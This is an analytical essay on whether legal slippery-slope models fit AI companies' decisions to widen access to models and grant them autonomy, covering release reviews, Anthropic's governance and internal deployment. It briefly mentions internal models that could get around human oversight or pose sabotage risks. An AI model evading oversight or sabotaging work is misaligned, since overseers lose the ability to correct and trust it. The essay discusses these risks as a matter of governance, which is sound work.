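# Do legal slippery-slope models fit companies' decisions to deploy AI?

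## What do legal slippery-slope models assume, and how do AI companies decide?

People make a slippery-slope argument when they oppose a step, which may itself be harmless or even good, because they think it will make a worse step more likely. They argue this way about gun registration (which might lead to confiscation), abortion limits, euthanasia and police powers. Some analysts dismiss all such arguments as fallacies, but in the early 2000s a few scholars took them more seriously and asked how one law or ruling could make the next more likely.

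Legal slippery-slope models describe the state, and the people in them are voters, legislators and judges. But a few competing companies make most decisions about who may use an artificial intelligence (AI) system and how much it may do unsupervised. Two of the largest are Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. Some of these companies' decisions are access steps, which let more people or organisations use a model. Others are autonomy steps, which let a model do more without human approval. Whether one such step can lead to the next, as one law can lead to another, depends a good deal on whether companies have conditions similar to those in a legislature.

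### How one law can make another likelier

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), is the widest survey of how one decision can lead to another. It defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will later take a decision B, which you oppose. A need not make B certain, and B need not be a more extreme version of A. The route from A to B may be logical or psychological, may run through a court or a parliament, and may take one large move or many small ones. Step A is the earlier and milder decision, step B is the later and more far-reaching one, and 0 is the position before either.

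Volokh disputes the usual reply that we can take A today and refuse B tomorrow because a sensible line separates them. He points out that "there's a different 'we' involved", since the people who like A and dislike B will not decide on B by themselves. They have to guess where other citizens, judges and legislators will draw the line, and they can infer little from the fact that a good place to draw it exists. For example, registering a gun is plainly different from seizing it, but police can use a list of registered owners to work out which houses to search, which makes seizure easier. Confiscation did eventually follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh concedes that nobody can be sure the registers helped to cause it.

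This can happen without anyone changing their mind. For example, a city considers putting video cameras on street lamps. Under step A, the police recycle the tapes every 24 hours and use no face-recognition software. Under step B, they archive the tapes and run face recognition on them. Ignoring cost, 20% of the public want no cameras, 20% want only A, and 60% want B but would accept A if they couldn't get B. But 30% of each of the last two groups would vote against any cameras because of the expense. That leaves 14% of the public (70% of 20%) willing to pay for limited cameras and 42% (70% of 60%) willing to pay for full surveillance.

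| Proposal | Who votes for it | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 straight to B | Supporters of full surveillance who accept the cost | 42% | Fails |
| From 0 to A | The same 42%, plus the 14% who accept the cost of limited cameras | 56% | Passes |
| From A to B, with the cameras already up | Everyone who wants full surveillance | 60% | Passes |

The first and last rows differ because of the 18% of the public who liked full surveillance and objected only to its price. Once the city has paid, they no longer object. The voters with the most to regret are the 14% who wanted limited cameras and agreed to pay for them. A could not have passed without their votes, and by supporting it they helped bring about the outcome they like least.

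This is a cost-lowering slope, in which A makes B easier to carry out. A can reduce B's financial cost, but it can also provide experience or legal grounds for B. A small school-voucher scheme can teach officials how to run a large one, and voters who opposed the large scheme only because they expected it to be badly run may then support it. American police could not lawfully search every house for guns, but an entry in a gun register might give a magistrate grounds to issue a warrant. Volokh advises anyone weighing a proposal to ask what information, tools, experience and legal powers it would give the government, and which later actions those would make easier. Because he invented his percentages, his example shows that a slope can occur among voters with fixed opinions, but not how often one does.

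His other mechanisms work differently:

- An enforcement-need slope starts with a mild ban, after which people who never wanted the ban support harsh enforcement because they think a flouted law is worse still.
- In an equality slope, granting A to some people creates pressure, or a legal duty, to grant the like to others.
- An attitude-altering slope works by persuasion: people see that A is now the law and come to think B acceptable too.
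- Small-change tolerance is the tendency to let a step pass because it is too small to be worth a fight, and enough small steps add up to B.
- Political power shifts when A changes the number or influence of the people who would resist B, as when burdensome registration leaves fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation.
- Political momentum comes from the victory itself, which makes the winning side look strong and helps it to win over legislators for B.
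- Precedent works through courts, where judges who have accepted A treat it as a reason to accept B.

Volokh does not think all of these mechanisms operate everywhere. He sketches six routes from gun registration to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. Both are cost-lowering routes, one through the police budget and the other through the law on searches.

He also concedes that slopes are unlikely among voters or legislators who are fully rational, have unlimited time for politics and hold single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose 30% want no cameras, 40% want limited cameras (A) and 30% want full surveillance (B), and everyone prefers the middle option to the opposite extreme. The middle group can vote with the supporters of full surveillance to introduce limited cameras, and then with the opponents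 of cameras to block full surveillance. If B was unpopular before A, it remains unpopular afterwards.

The slope in the camera vote comes from people who rank no cameras first, full surveillance second and limited cameras third, because they think a city that has bought cameras may as well use them. Putting the middle option last makes their preference multi-peaked, and Volokh reworks the vote with six groups of voters to show this. Several of the other mechanisms depend on people being busy, ill-informed or guided by rules of thumb. We can therefore test any claimed slope, in a parliament or elsewhere, by checking whether enough people are inattentive, or like the middle option least, to decide the matter.

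### Slopes as chains of arguments

The economists Rizzo and Whitman take another approach in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*. They start from the fact that people who make law and policy have to justify what they do, and they treat a slope as primarily a chain of arguments in which accepting one makes the next easier to accept. In their account, every slippery-slope argument has three components: a first argument and decision that seem acceptable, a later "danger case" that is clearly unacceptable, and a process by which accepting the first makes people more likely to accept the second.

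One of their examples is the attempt by Skokie, a village in Illinois, to stop a Nazi group from demonstrating in uniform. A federal appeals court struck down the village's ordinance. The judges reasoned that if officials could ban a demonstration because it might inflict "psychic trauma", they might go on to ban speech that causes anger, then unrest, then merely dispute.

How far such a chain runs depends on which cases the deciders count as similar, which in turn depends on the theory they hold. An orange is like a banana because both are fruit, and a banana is like a cigar because both are long and thin, but that doesn't make an orange like a cigar. Rizzo and Whitman conclude that nobody can predict slippage between two decisions without knowing the principle the deciders use to compare cases. Their theory leaves out purely causal slopes, but it covers changed costs when these affect somebody's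 reasons, as when a price ceiling on milk cuts production and consumers then demand price controls on cows. The camera vote would fit the theory if the 18% argued, "we have paid for them, so let us use them".

Rizzo and Whitman also distinguish processes that one person could go through alone from processes that need many people. Robinson Crusoe might approve of rest and slide by analogy into approving of laziness. Volokh's definition excludes this case because it requires other people to bring about B. The difference matters for a company, since the same executive may well take both steps. Critics object that a rational person who foresaw B would count its harm against A from the start, or would refuse B when the time came. Rizzo and Whitman accept that these objections defeat some slippery-slope arguments but deny that they defeat all of them. The objections seem strongest against a single,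 far-sighted decision-maker and weakest against a crowd.

Taken together, the two accounts rest on seven features of public lawmaking:

- Many people decide, and they disagree. Someone who likes A and dislikes B has reason to fear A because of what the others will do.
- A proposal needs a certain share of the votes, so a modest group that changes sides can carry B.
- Most voters pay little attention. They overlook small changes and take the existing law as a guide to what is acceptable.
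- Courts give reasons for their rulings, and later judges have to reckon with those reasons.
- A constitution can put some versions of B out of reach.
- One legislature makes the law for a given place. No rival legislature can hang its own cameras on the same lamp posts.
- Statutes, votes and rulings are on the public record, so opponents of B can find out about A and organise.

Volokh states some of these assumptions explicitly, such as inattention and the role of constitutional rights. Others, especially that of a single lawmaker, are so ordinary in a legal setting that he doesn't need to state them.

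### Who signs off on a release

The closest thing to a vote inside an AI company is the release review, in which the company checks a model and decides whether to release it more widely. The company publishes part of this procedure in its safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends safeguards. "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendations, even unanimous ones, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the advisers assess the risk left after safeguards and tell the leadership whether a model is "safe enough to deploy".

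OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 exists mainly to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It refers readers to the older framework for details of who decides on deployment, so the 2025 division of roles apparently still holds. Its thresholds concern the model, not how many people support a decision. In the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model without further safeguards. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment" informed by test results. Unlike a voter who loses 56 to 44, an employee who thinks the model has crossed a threshold has no count to check and can only argue the point.

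The board committee's power is less clear. "Oversight" might mean a right to block a release or a right to be told about it. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right" over the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. "Supposedly" is a critic's word, but it is fair to ask how much power that right gives the committee. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The same people may still approve releases, but different staff now prepare the evidence they read.

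Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, staff experts assess the dangers of the company's models and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. The board of directors and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receive the report and the decision afterwards.

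Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. When it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis. Like OpenAI, Anthropic declines to say in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a danger threshold, because the technology is moving too fast. So two people usually make the decision, using a good deal of judgement.

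There is one exception. Anthropic may defend a decision on a marginal-risk baseline, which means judging a release by how much risk it adds beyond that of competitors' available models, not by its total risk. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Trust must also both explicitly approve the report.

Other people can make a bad decision awkward but cannot stop it. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Since Anthropic amended the policy in April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The company asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, but they have no veto. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) find in *Who Can Say No?* that at most AI laboratories outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Because they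 regard an untried authority to stop a release as only a claim, they would also discount the internal powers until someone has used or tested them.

It can be hard to identify when a company decided to release a model, because the release may be the last of hundreds of choices. People at the company have already chosen which tests to run, which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor, and by the formal review those choices may have made the release almost inevitable. A legislature also makes earlier choices in committees and drafting sessions, but its process ends with a recorded vote on a text.

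### Days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Bloomberg Businessweek gives a rare account of a release review under pressure. In February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team sent a message to Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. They feared that without the right safeguards the model could help someone make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion.

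At the time, Anthropic's policy sorted models into numbered safety levels. Every model it had released was at level 2 or below, where a model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably useful ones. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use such a weapon. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached level 3, Anthropic would have had to strengthen its safeguards and, until it did, weaken the model, block some of its answers or withhold it.

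The staff who test for such dangers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, where they ran tests in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts while Amodei joined by video. Then they offered to work through the nights and finish in 72 hours to keep to the schedule. Amodei recalls answering, "If you do that, you will not do a good job", and told them to take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late, a delay Amodei called "painful".

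The safety staff and the chief executive hardly disagreed. The staff raised the alarm, and Amodei, the chief executive, insisted on more time than they had asked for. The quotations about the episode come from Amodei, who has an interest in how it looks, but the account still indicates who decides. Bloomberg Businessweek mentions no vote and no appeal to the board. Amodei didn't need a majority to delay the release, and nobody who wanted it on time could have outvoted him. He settled the date by judging the quality of a test. A less patient chief executive, or one facing a rival's launch the next morning, could have accepted the 72-hour offer, and very few people would have known there had been a choice.

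### Who can overrule the chief executive

Shareholders vote on some decisions above management, and Anthropic's rules for those votes are unusual. The rules became public when the company filed to sell shares on the stock market in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share. The share brings no profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide. Holders of ordinary shares, including the public, divide the other 49.9%. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes follow the split among the ordinary shares. The special share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

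According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the company has seven directors after the November listing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of them through its own special share, and the general shareholder vote, which the founders control, fills the other three seats. Sitting trustees choose new trustees. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside investors, each own more than 13% of the company, but their class of stock has no vote on general matters. Zinner notes, however, that suppliers have some contractual leverage over Anthropic's financing.

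None of these votes is about a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that founders and trustees pick the directors, the directors supervise management, and executives and staff decide how to build and deploy Claude. Anthropic expressly states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who thought a release was reckless could advise against it, brief the directors and eventually replace some of them. The trustees come close to making a release decision themselves only in the case of marginal risk, where the Trust must approve the report. That power comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can change after consulting the Trust.

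The founders have more power than choosing three of the seven directors gives them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four serving members are the head of a health charity, a national-security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Amodei, who signs off on Risk Reports, is one of the seven founders, so he helps choose three of the directors who supervise him, but not the other four.

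Far fewer people decide at an AI company than in the street-camera vote, and they know each other and hold their positions for years. Volokh's moderates had to guess what millions of strangers would do next, but an Anthropic trustee who approves of step A and fears step B can call the people who will decide on B.

### Use that needs no release

A company can also take an autonomy step without releasing anything. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The system is past the research stage and does work for the company, such as writing code or running experiments.

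Internal versions often have fewer safeguards. Some companies use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. They may also let an internal system read private code, change experimental code, start training runs or call on other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite the system's instructions. Engineers can also alter it continuously, whereas public products tend to come in versions, each of which offers an occasion for review. It may therefore be hard to say when an internal system went from assisting employees to working unsupervised.

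Internal use also deprives outsiders of the user complaints, independent tests, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors that follow a public release, so officials depend on what the company tells them. The law offers limited help. Kwon and Casper reviewed four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026. The California and New York statutes mention internal use, but leave the key word "extensively" undefined and call for quarterly summaries. The European Union's AI Act probably covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built and used solely for scientific research. A bill then before the US Congress would start enforcement only at external release.

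The companies' own frameworks partly fill the gap. OpenAI applies its governance framework to models it has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight. Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those of models it has already covered. At a minimum, this includes any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it is using such a model, so the deadline depends on the company's own finding and the model is already in use by then.

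## Can one company's two steps form a slope?

Under Volokh's definition, decision A has to make it more likely that *others* will bring about decision B. In a city, the others are the rest of the voters. If one company takes both steps and we treat it as a single decider, there are no others, so it isn't clear that the definition can apply.

The street-camera vote is one way to check this. Volokh sorts the public into the six possible rankings of no cameras (0), limited cameras (A) and full surveillance (B). He assumes that any change needs 55% of the vote, because legislatures have features that make change harder, such as a second chamber. The right-hand column of this table adds what a person with each ranking would do if they decided alone.

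| Ranking, best to worst | Share of voters | Choice if deciding alone |
|---|---|---|
| None, limited, full | 26% | Stays with no cameras |
| None, full, limited | 18% | Stays with no cameras |
| Limited, none, full | 14% | Installs limited cameras and stops |
| Limited, full, none | 0% | Installs limited cameras and stops |
| Full, none, limited | 0% | Goes straight to full surveillance |
| Full, limited, none | 42% | Goes to full surveillance, in one move or two |

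Together, these voters slide from no cameras to full surveillance, but no single voter in the table would install limited cameras and then end up with full surveillance against their own wishes. The same holds for any A and B. Someone who chooses to move from 0 to A and then to B prefers A to 0 and B to A. If their ranking is consistent and stays fixed, they also prefer B to 0, so B was their favourite from the start.

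The city moves from A to B because different people cast the deciding votes at each step. People who want only limited cameras help pass A, and people who don't want to waste the cameras the city has already bought help pass B.

Whether a slope can form also depends on the voting rule. Suppose the same two people must both agree to every step, as may be the case for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer who sign off on Anthropic's deployments. Both steps pass only if each of them prefers A to 0 and later B to A, so both wanted B most all along. This kind of slope needs a different coalition for each step, which is impossible when the same two people must approve both.

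Enforcement-need slopes run into the same difficulty. In Volokh's example, 20% of voters would rather keep marijuana legal but think a ban nobody enforces is worse than a strict one. A strict ban gets only 50% at first and fails. A lenient ban passes with 60%, and strict enforcement then passes with 60% because the 20% now support it. A chief executive with the same preferences as that 20% would never introduce the lenient ban, because it would be the executive's least preferred option.

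Inside a company, then, an enforcement-need slope requires either that someone else imposed the half-hearted rule or that nobody foresaw how people would treat it. For example, a company might let an AI agent change its code as long as an engineer approves each change. If hundreds of requests arrive, the engineers may click "approve" without reading them. The managers may then decide that a check nobody performs is worse than no check, because it gives false comfort. They could start auditing the approvals, which is Volokh's route to stricter enforcement, or they could abolish the rule, which would be an autonomy step. Volokh's voters couldn't easily go back, since only 50% would vote to make marijuana legal again, but a manager can drop an internal rule in an afternoon. The same irritation can therefore lead a company either to enforce the rule more strictly or to abolish it.

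### Twenty ahead, and one person with regrets

Step A can change the cost of step B, so B may be worth taking after A even if it isn't worth taking today. Suppose a company has an AI agent to sell. Step A is a pilot in which a few customers use the agent and approve its actions. Step B is a general release in which the agent acts unsupervised. In invented figures, A is worth 60 and costs 50. B is worth 100 in total and costs 110 if the company goes straight to it. After the pilot, the company already has monitoring tools and trained support staff, so B costs only 30 more.

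The company's safety lead accepts all these figures but subtracts another 35 from B for harm to outsiders, which the company doesn't count.

| Route | Value | Total cost | Company's result | Safety lead's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 60 | 50 | +10 | +10 |
| Straight to B | 100 | 110 | −10 | −45 |
| A, then B | 100 | 80 | +20 | −15 |

The company at first rejects B and accepts A. Then it sees that spending another 30 will add another 40 of value, so it accepts B and ends up 20 ahead in total. This is an example of cost-lowering, but the company doesn't regret either step, because it would have planned both from the beginning if it had seen the whole table in advance.

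The safety lead does regret backing A. They opposed B, and by their own judgment they are now worse off than if the company had done nothing. For them, the two steps form a slope in exactly Volokh's sense, with their colleagues as the "others."

Volokh divides the decision about A into how much you like A, how much you dislike B, and how likely A is to lead others to support B. With these figures, if *p* is the chance that B follows A, the safety lead should back A only if 10(1 − *p*) − 15*p* is above zero, which requires *p* to be below 40%. In this company B is nearly certain to follow, and the safety lead may even have seen it on the product roadmap, so they should have opposed the pilot.

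If they had blocked the pilot, though, the company would have lost a step that everyone there considered worthwhile. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, where a good first step fails because people reasonably fear that it will lead to a bad second one.

A company's two steps can therefore form a slope for an employee, a trustee or a member of the public without forming one for the company. Rivals also count as "others", since one company's A may lead another to take B.

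### How one decider can still slide

The argument from the table assumes a decider with a fixed ranking and accurate forecasts, and real companies may have neither.

Future costs are easy to misjudge. Rizzo and Whitman imagine a country that adopts publicly funded healthcare. Taxpayers now bear the cost of other people's risky habits, so they come to support rules on diet that they would once have rejected, even though their underlying preferences haven't changed. The same can happen to the company with the AI agent. Suppose B is worth only 70, so that even after A it would leave the company 10 behind. The company takes A, meaning to stop there, but then discovers that staff have to check the pilot customers' requests by hand, at a cost of 25, and that a general release would make the checks unnecessary. Staying at A now leaves it 15 behind, going on to B leaves it 10 behind, and withdrawing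 the pilot would waste the whole 50. It takes B and ends up worse off than if it had done nothing. This is a real slope, even though one company made both decisions and each was sensible given what it knew at the time.

A company can also keep its name while its managers or owners change, so the people who choose B may include nobody who chose A. An executive who approved a cautious pilot and then retired has as much reason as any voter to worry about what others will decide later.

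A person's preferences can also change, perhaps because running A made B seem normal. Rizzo and Whitman answer the objection that B can't be so bad if the people who choose it like it at the time. They reply that we needn't be indifferent to which values our future selves will hold. That seems right, but whether a company has slid then depends partly on whose judgement we trust, and a company that is pleased with B won't say that it has.

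Weak self-control works differently, since the person knows all along that B is a mistake. Rizzo and Whitman describe someone who accepts that A will probably lead to a harm greater than its benefits, but chooses A anyway when the moment comes. Suppose an executive gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate, and B will bring in 40 on launch day and do 60 worth of damage a year later. Months before launch, the executive halves both amounts, weighs 20 against 30, and resolves to refuse B. On launch day the gain counts as the full 40 while the damage still counts as 30, so the executive accepts. Some economists doubt that it is useful to assume such preferences, though they are probably familiar to anyone who has faced a deadline.

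Finally, some people have a say on A but not on B. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could approve a limited release that the company defends on a marginal-risk baseline. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could later widen that release for other reasons without the trustees' approval. A trustee who liked the limited release but disliked the wide one would be in the same position as the 14% in the camera vote.

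Rizzo and Whitman give another example with a single private decision-maker. A student who missed an exam asks a professor for a later sitting, and the professor refuses because the rule requires a doctor's note. The student replies that a great-aunt has died, and that the rule exists to allow for good reasons. If the professor gives in, it may be unclear whether this is an exception to the rule or a new rule. Rizzo and Whitman use the case to show how an argument about a decision can turn into an argument about the rule behind it. They don't present it as a slope, but it can easily become one. If the next student has lost a more distant relative, and the one after that a family friend, a professor who wants to treat similar cases alike may end up granting requests that would have seemed absurd at the start.

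The argument from the table doesn't apply to the professor, who compares each request only with the one before and never ranks all the possible policies. Someone who prefers B to A and A to 0 should prefer B to 0, but each excuse can resemble the one before it without the tenth being anything like the first. A company that judges each release mainly by its similarity to the previous one could slide in the same way, even if its managers all agree.

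### Do owners want the same thing?

When several people decide by vote, their choices can lead back to where they started. Rizzo and Whitman give an example with three groups of voters. One group, with 49%, wants generous welfare but prefers the status quo to generous welfare with immigration limits. Another 49% like the status quo best but prefer generous welfare with limits to generous welfare without them. The remaining 2% want both policies. Generous welfare beats the status quo by 51 to 49, and adding the limits then wins by 51 to 49, although 98% would rather have neither policy than both. A third vote could restore the status quo and start the cycle again, but Rizzo and Whitman point out that going back is often expensive, so voters get stuck with both policies.

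According to one argument in corporate law, this should rarely happen to shareholders. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two American legal scholars, argued in 1983 that a company's shareholders have much the same preferences because they want the company to be worth more. Henry Hansmann, also an American legal scholar, used a similar idea to explain why investors own so many large firms, arguing that owners who share an aim find it easier to make decisions together. If all the owners rank the options alike, they belong to the same row of the camera table, and a vote among them gives the same result as one person deciding. They may still disagree about forecasts, but that is a disagreement about facts rather than preferences.

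The argument is much weaker for a company with a public mission. Anthropic's founders say they want to make AI safe as well as profitable, and people who hold both aims can weigh them differently and have multi-peaked preferences. Dario Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy by arguing that a safety-focused company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry. Someone could accept this and still wish that nobody were building frontier models. That person would rank no frontier company first, a leading one second, and a cautious one that trails its rivals last, since it would add to the race without influencing it.

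Suppose a board has seven directors, as Anthropic's does, with such a mixture of preferences. Three want a wide release most and a limited one second. Two want a limited release most and would rather have none than a wide one. Two want no release most and a limited one least. If the board votes on going straight from no release to a wide one, the proposal gets three votes and fails. A limited release gets five votes, and moving from limited to wide then gets five as well. These directors are invented, and Anthropic's board doesn't usually decide on releases, but the example suggests that a small board with mixed aims can slide as a city can.

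There is a little evidence on whether money and mission divided Anthropic's shareholders in 2026. On 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's stock began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). If investors had thought the delay would cost them money, we would expect a fall. However, rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, and these may have moved the price instead. The investors who set the price also have little control over the company.

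### When the objectors leave

A step can also change who works for a company and who owns it. *Policy Persistence and Drift in Organizations* (Gieczewski, 2021) models this for bodies whose members vote on policy and can join or leave, such as cities and trade unions. In the model, people who dislike a policy leave and people who like it join, and the new membership then votes for a policy further in the same direction.

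In the model, each person has a favourite policy on a line from −1 to 1. The current members vote, everyone sees the result, and each person then decides whether to be a member in the next period. In a simple version, membership is worth *C* − (*α* − *x*)², where *α* is the person's favourite policy, *x* is the actual policy and *C* is the general attraction of membership. Non-members get zero, so members leave once the policy is too far from what they want.

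Gieczewski gives the example of a town with a tax rate of 0.20 whose median voter would prefer 0.18. A rate of 0.18 would attract different residents, whose median voter would want 0.16, and their successors would want 0.15. If nobody looks ahead, the rate falls to perhaps 0.10. A first median voter who foresees this might therefore prefer to keep the rate at 0.20.

In Gieczewski's model, patient, far-sighted members slow the slide but don't stop it. A very small tax cut gives the median voter a small immediate gain. It also hands the next decision to somebody else, but that person wants almost the same thing, so the median voter loses less by giving up control than they gain from the cut. The median voter therefore takes the cut, and the next median voter does the same. Fear of the slope can stop the movement altogether only if small changes are impossible, for example if a country can extend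 the vote to all taxpayers but not to just the next 1% of earners.

In the model, this slope forms without multi-peaked preferences and without anyone changing their mind. Volokh found slopes unlikely under such conditions, but in his example of a vote on cameras, the voters stayed the same throughout.

In the model, a minority can also end up in charge. In one of Gieczewski's examples, 60% of the population are moderates, but extremists are more willing to join a moderate organisation than moderates are to join an extreme one. The organisation settles on a policy that attracts only 28% of the population, all of them extremists. AI companies may have a similar imbalance if enthusiasts are more willing to work at a cautious laboratory than cautious people are to work at a reckless one.

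In February 2026, several safety researchers responsible for building safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week (Barrett, *AI safety shake-up*, 2026). On 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that they had left Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, as the heads of AI companies also called for a slowdown.

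These departures only partly resemble the model. Gieczewski assumes equal votes and majority rule, but the researchers had no vote on releases. When they leave, a company loses their advice, their test results and their willingness to object. That loss could matter a great deal if the chief executive relied on these, but very little otherwise.

Dissatisfied staff don't always leave, either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. In the model, people ignore their own influence when deciding whether to stay, because a single vote changes nothing, but a senior researcher in a company of modest size may reasonably stay to be heard. Someone who leaves can also speak more freely. Coxon, for example, addressed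 a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Gieczewski leaves out members who threaten to resign together to win concessions. Such threats may be the strongest leverage that staff without a vote have.

Anthropic's seven founders fit the model better because they do have votes. They control the special share together, so when a founder leaves, the group that decides how to use it changes. But newcomers can't simply join, as they can in a town, so the group's views could drift only through departures.

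A related paper, *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations* (Gieczewski and Kosterina, 2023), suggests why bad news may not stop a company. It studies an organisation deciding when to abandon an experiment. Poor results make every member more pessimistic, but they also drive out the most cautious members. Under some conditions the departures have the larger effect, and the organisation may continue the experiment forever even as evidence against it accumulates. An AI company whose worried employees resign after each alarming test could become more confident on average, even though everyone who stayed had become less confident.

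### Gaining supporters by taking the step

Departures are one way A can shift power towards the supporters of B. Volokh illustrates the political version with an imaginary public, half of whom own guns. Among owners, 80% oppose a handgun ban, compared with 25% of non-owners, so opponents make up 52.5% of the public. Then a law makes new buyers take an expensive safety course, and over the years owners shrink to 40% of the public. Opposition to the ban falls to 47%, although neither group has changed its views.

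A can also create supporters for B. Volokh notes that a new government programme produces beneficiaries and officials who gain if it grows. Similarly, a company's pilot of an AI agent produces a product team, a sales target and customers who ask for more. Neither the team nor the customers vote on the general release, but the team writes the forecasts that the executives read, and the customers can switch to a competitor. The company may have nobody whose job is to represent the people outside it who would bear the risks.

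A chief executive can respond by reassigning the people involved, which no legislature can do. According to Nolan, Amodei said in November that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on safety and security. The company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This is the opposite of what a political-power slope predicts, and it came after a year of resignations and public criticism. Amodei called the delay to the next model proactive and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. The criticism may still have contributed, but it is hard to find direct evidence that any resignation changed a particular deployment decision.

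## Do past spending and product roadmaps favour the next release?

Heavy spending on one release may favour the next in three ways, which people often group together as "sunk investment". The first release may leave behind tools, data and experience that make the second cheaper. Managers may persist because they don't want to write off what they have spent. And the company may have signed contracts, or made promises to investors, that it needs new revenue to honour.

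Take again the company whose pilot of an AI agent cost 50, and suppose a general release would bring in another 40:

- If the pilot's tools cut the cost of the release to 30, the company gains by going on. The 50 it has spent plays no part in the calculation.
- If the release costs 45, the company should stop. Managers who go on because they have already put in 50 will lose another 5. This is escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a course of action because of what has already gone into it, despite bad news about it.
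- If the release costs 45 but a large bill is due next month, the company may go on anyway, provided the 40 arrives before the bill and most of the 45 falls due later. In effect it is taking out an expensive loan.

We can tell these apart by considering a new owner who receives the pilot as a gift, with no debts and no past decisions to defend. The new owner would still benefit from a cheaper release but would have no reason to care about the lost 50 or the bill. Only the cheaper release is a cost-lowering slope like the one in the street-camera vote.

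### What a pilot leaves behind

Volokh's questions about information, tools, experience and legal powers apply to an AI agent too. Suppose step A is an agent that reads a customer's invoices and proposes payments, each of which an employee approves. In step B, the same agent pays without approval. By the time the developer considers B, A has left a good deal behind:

| Left behind by A | How it makes B cheaper |
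|---|---|
| Interfaces to the customer's email, accounts and bank | B uses the same connections |
| A permission system | Engineers change a setting instead of building a new product |
| Monitoring that flags odd payments | B needs it even more, and it already works |
| Records of approvals and refusals | They indicate which payments employees always approve |
| Customers' trained staff | They know how to instruct the agent and correct its mistakes |

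The approval records may matter most. If employees approved 9,900 of the last 10,000 payments, the sales team can argue that the approvals waste time, though this is weak evidence if the employees clicked without reading. But A strengthens the case for B only if A goes reasonably well. The records can also count against B, for example if one of the 100 refused payments would have emptied an account. Volokh similarly argues that a small school voucher scheme that fails completely may make voters more sceptical of a large one.

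Customers may also have given the agent more access than A requires. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access rules consistently. These permissions resemble the legal grounds that a gun register gives the police, because the customer has already granted most of the access that B needs.

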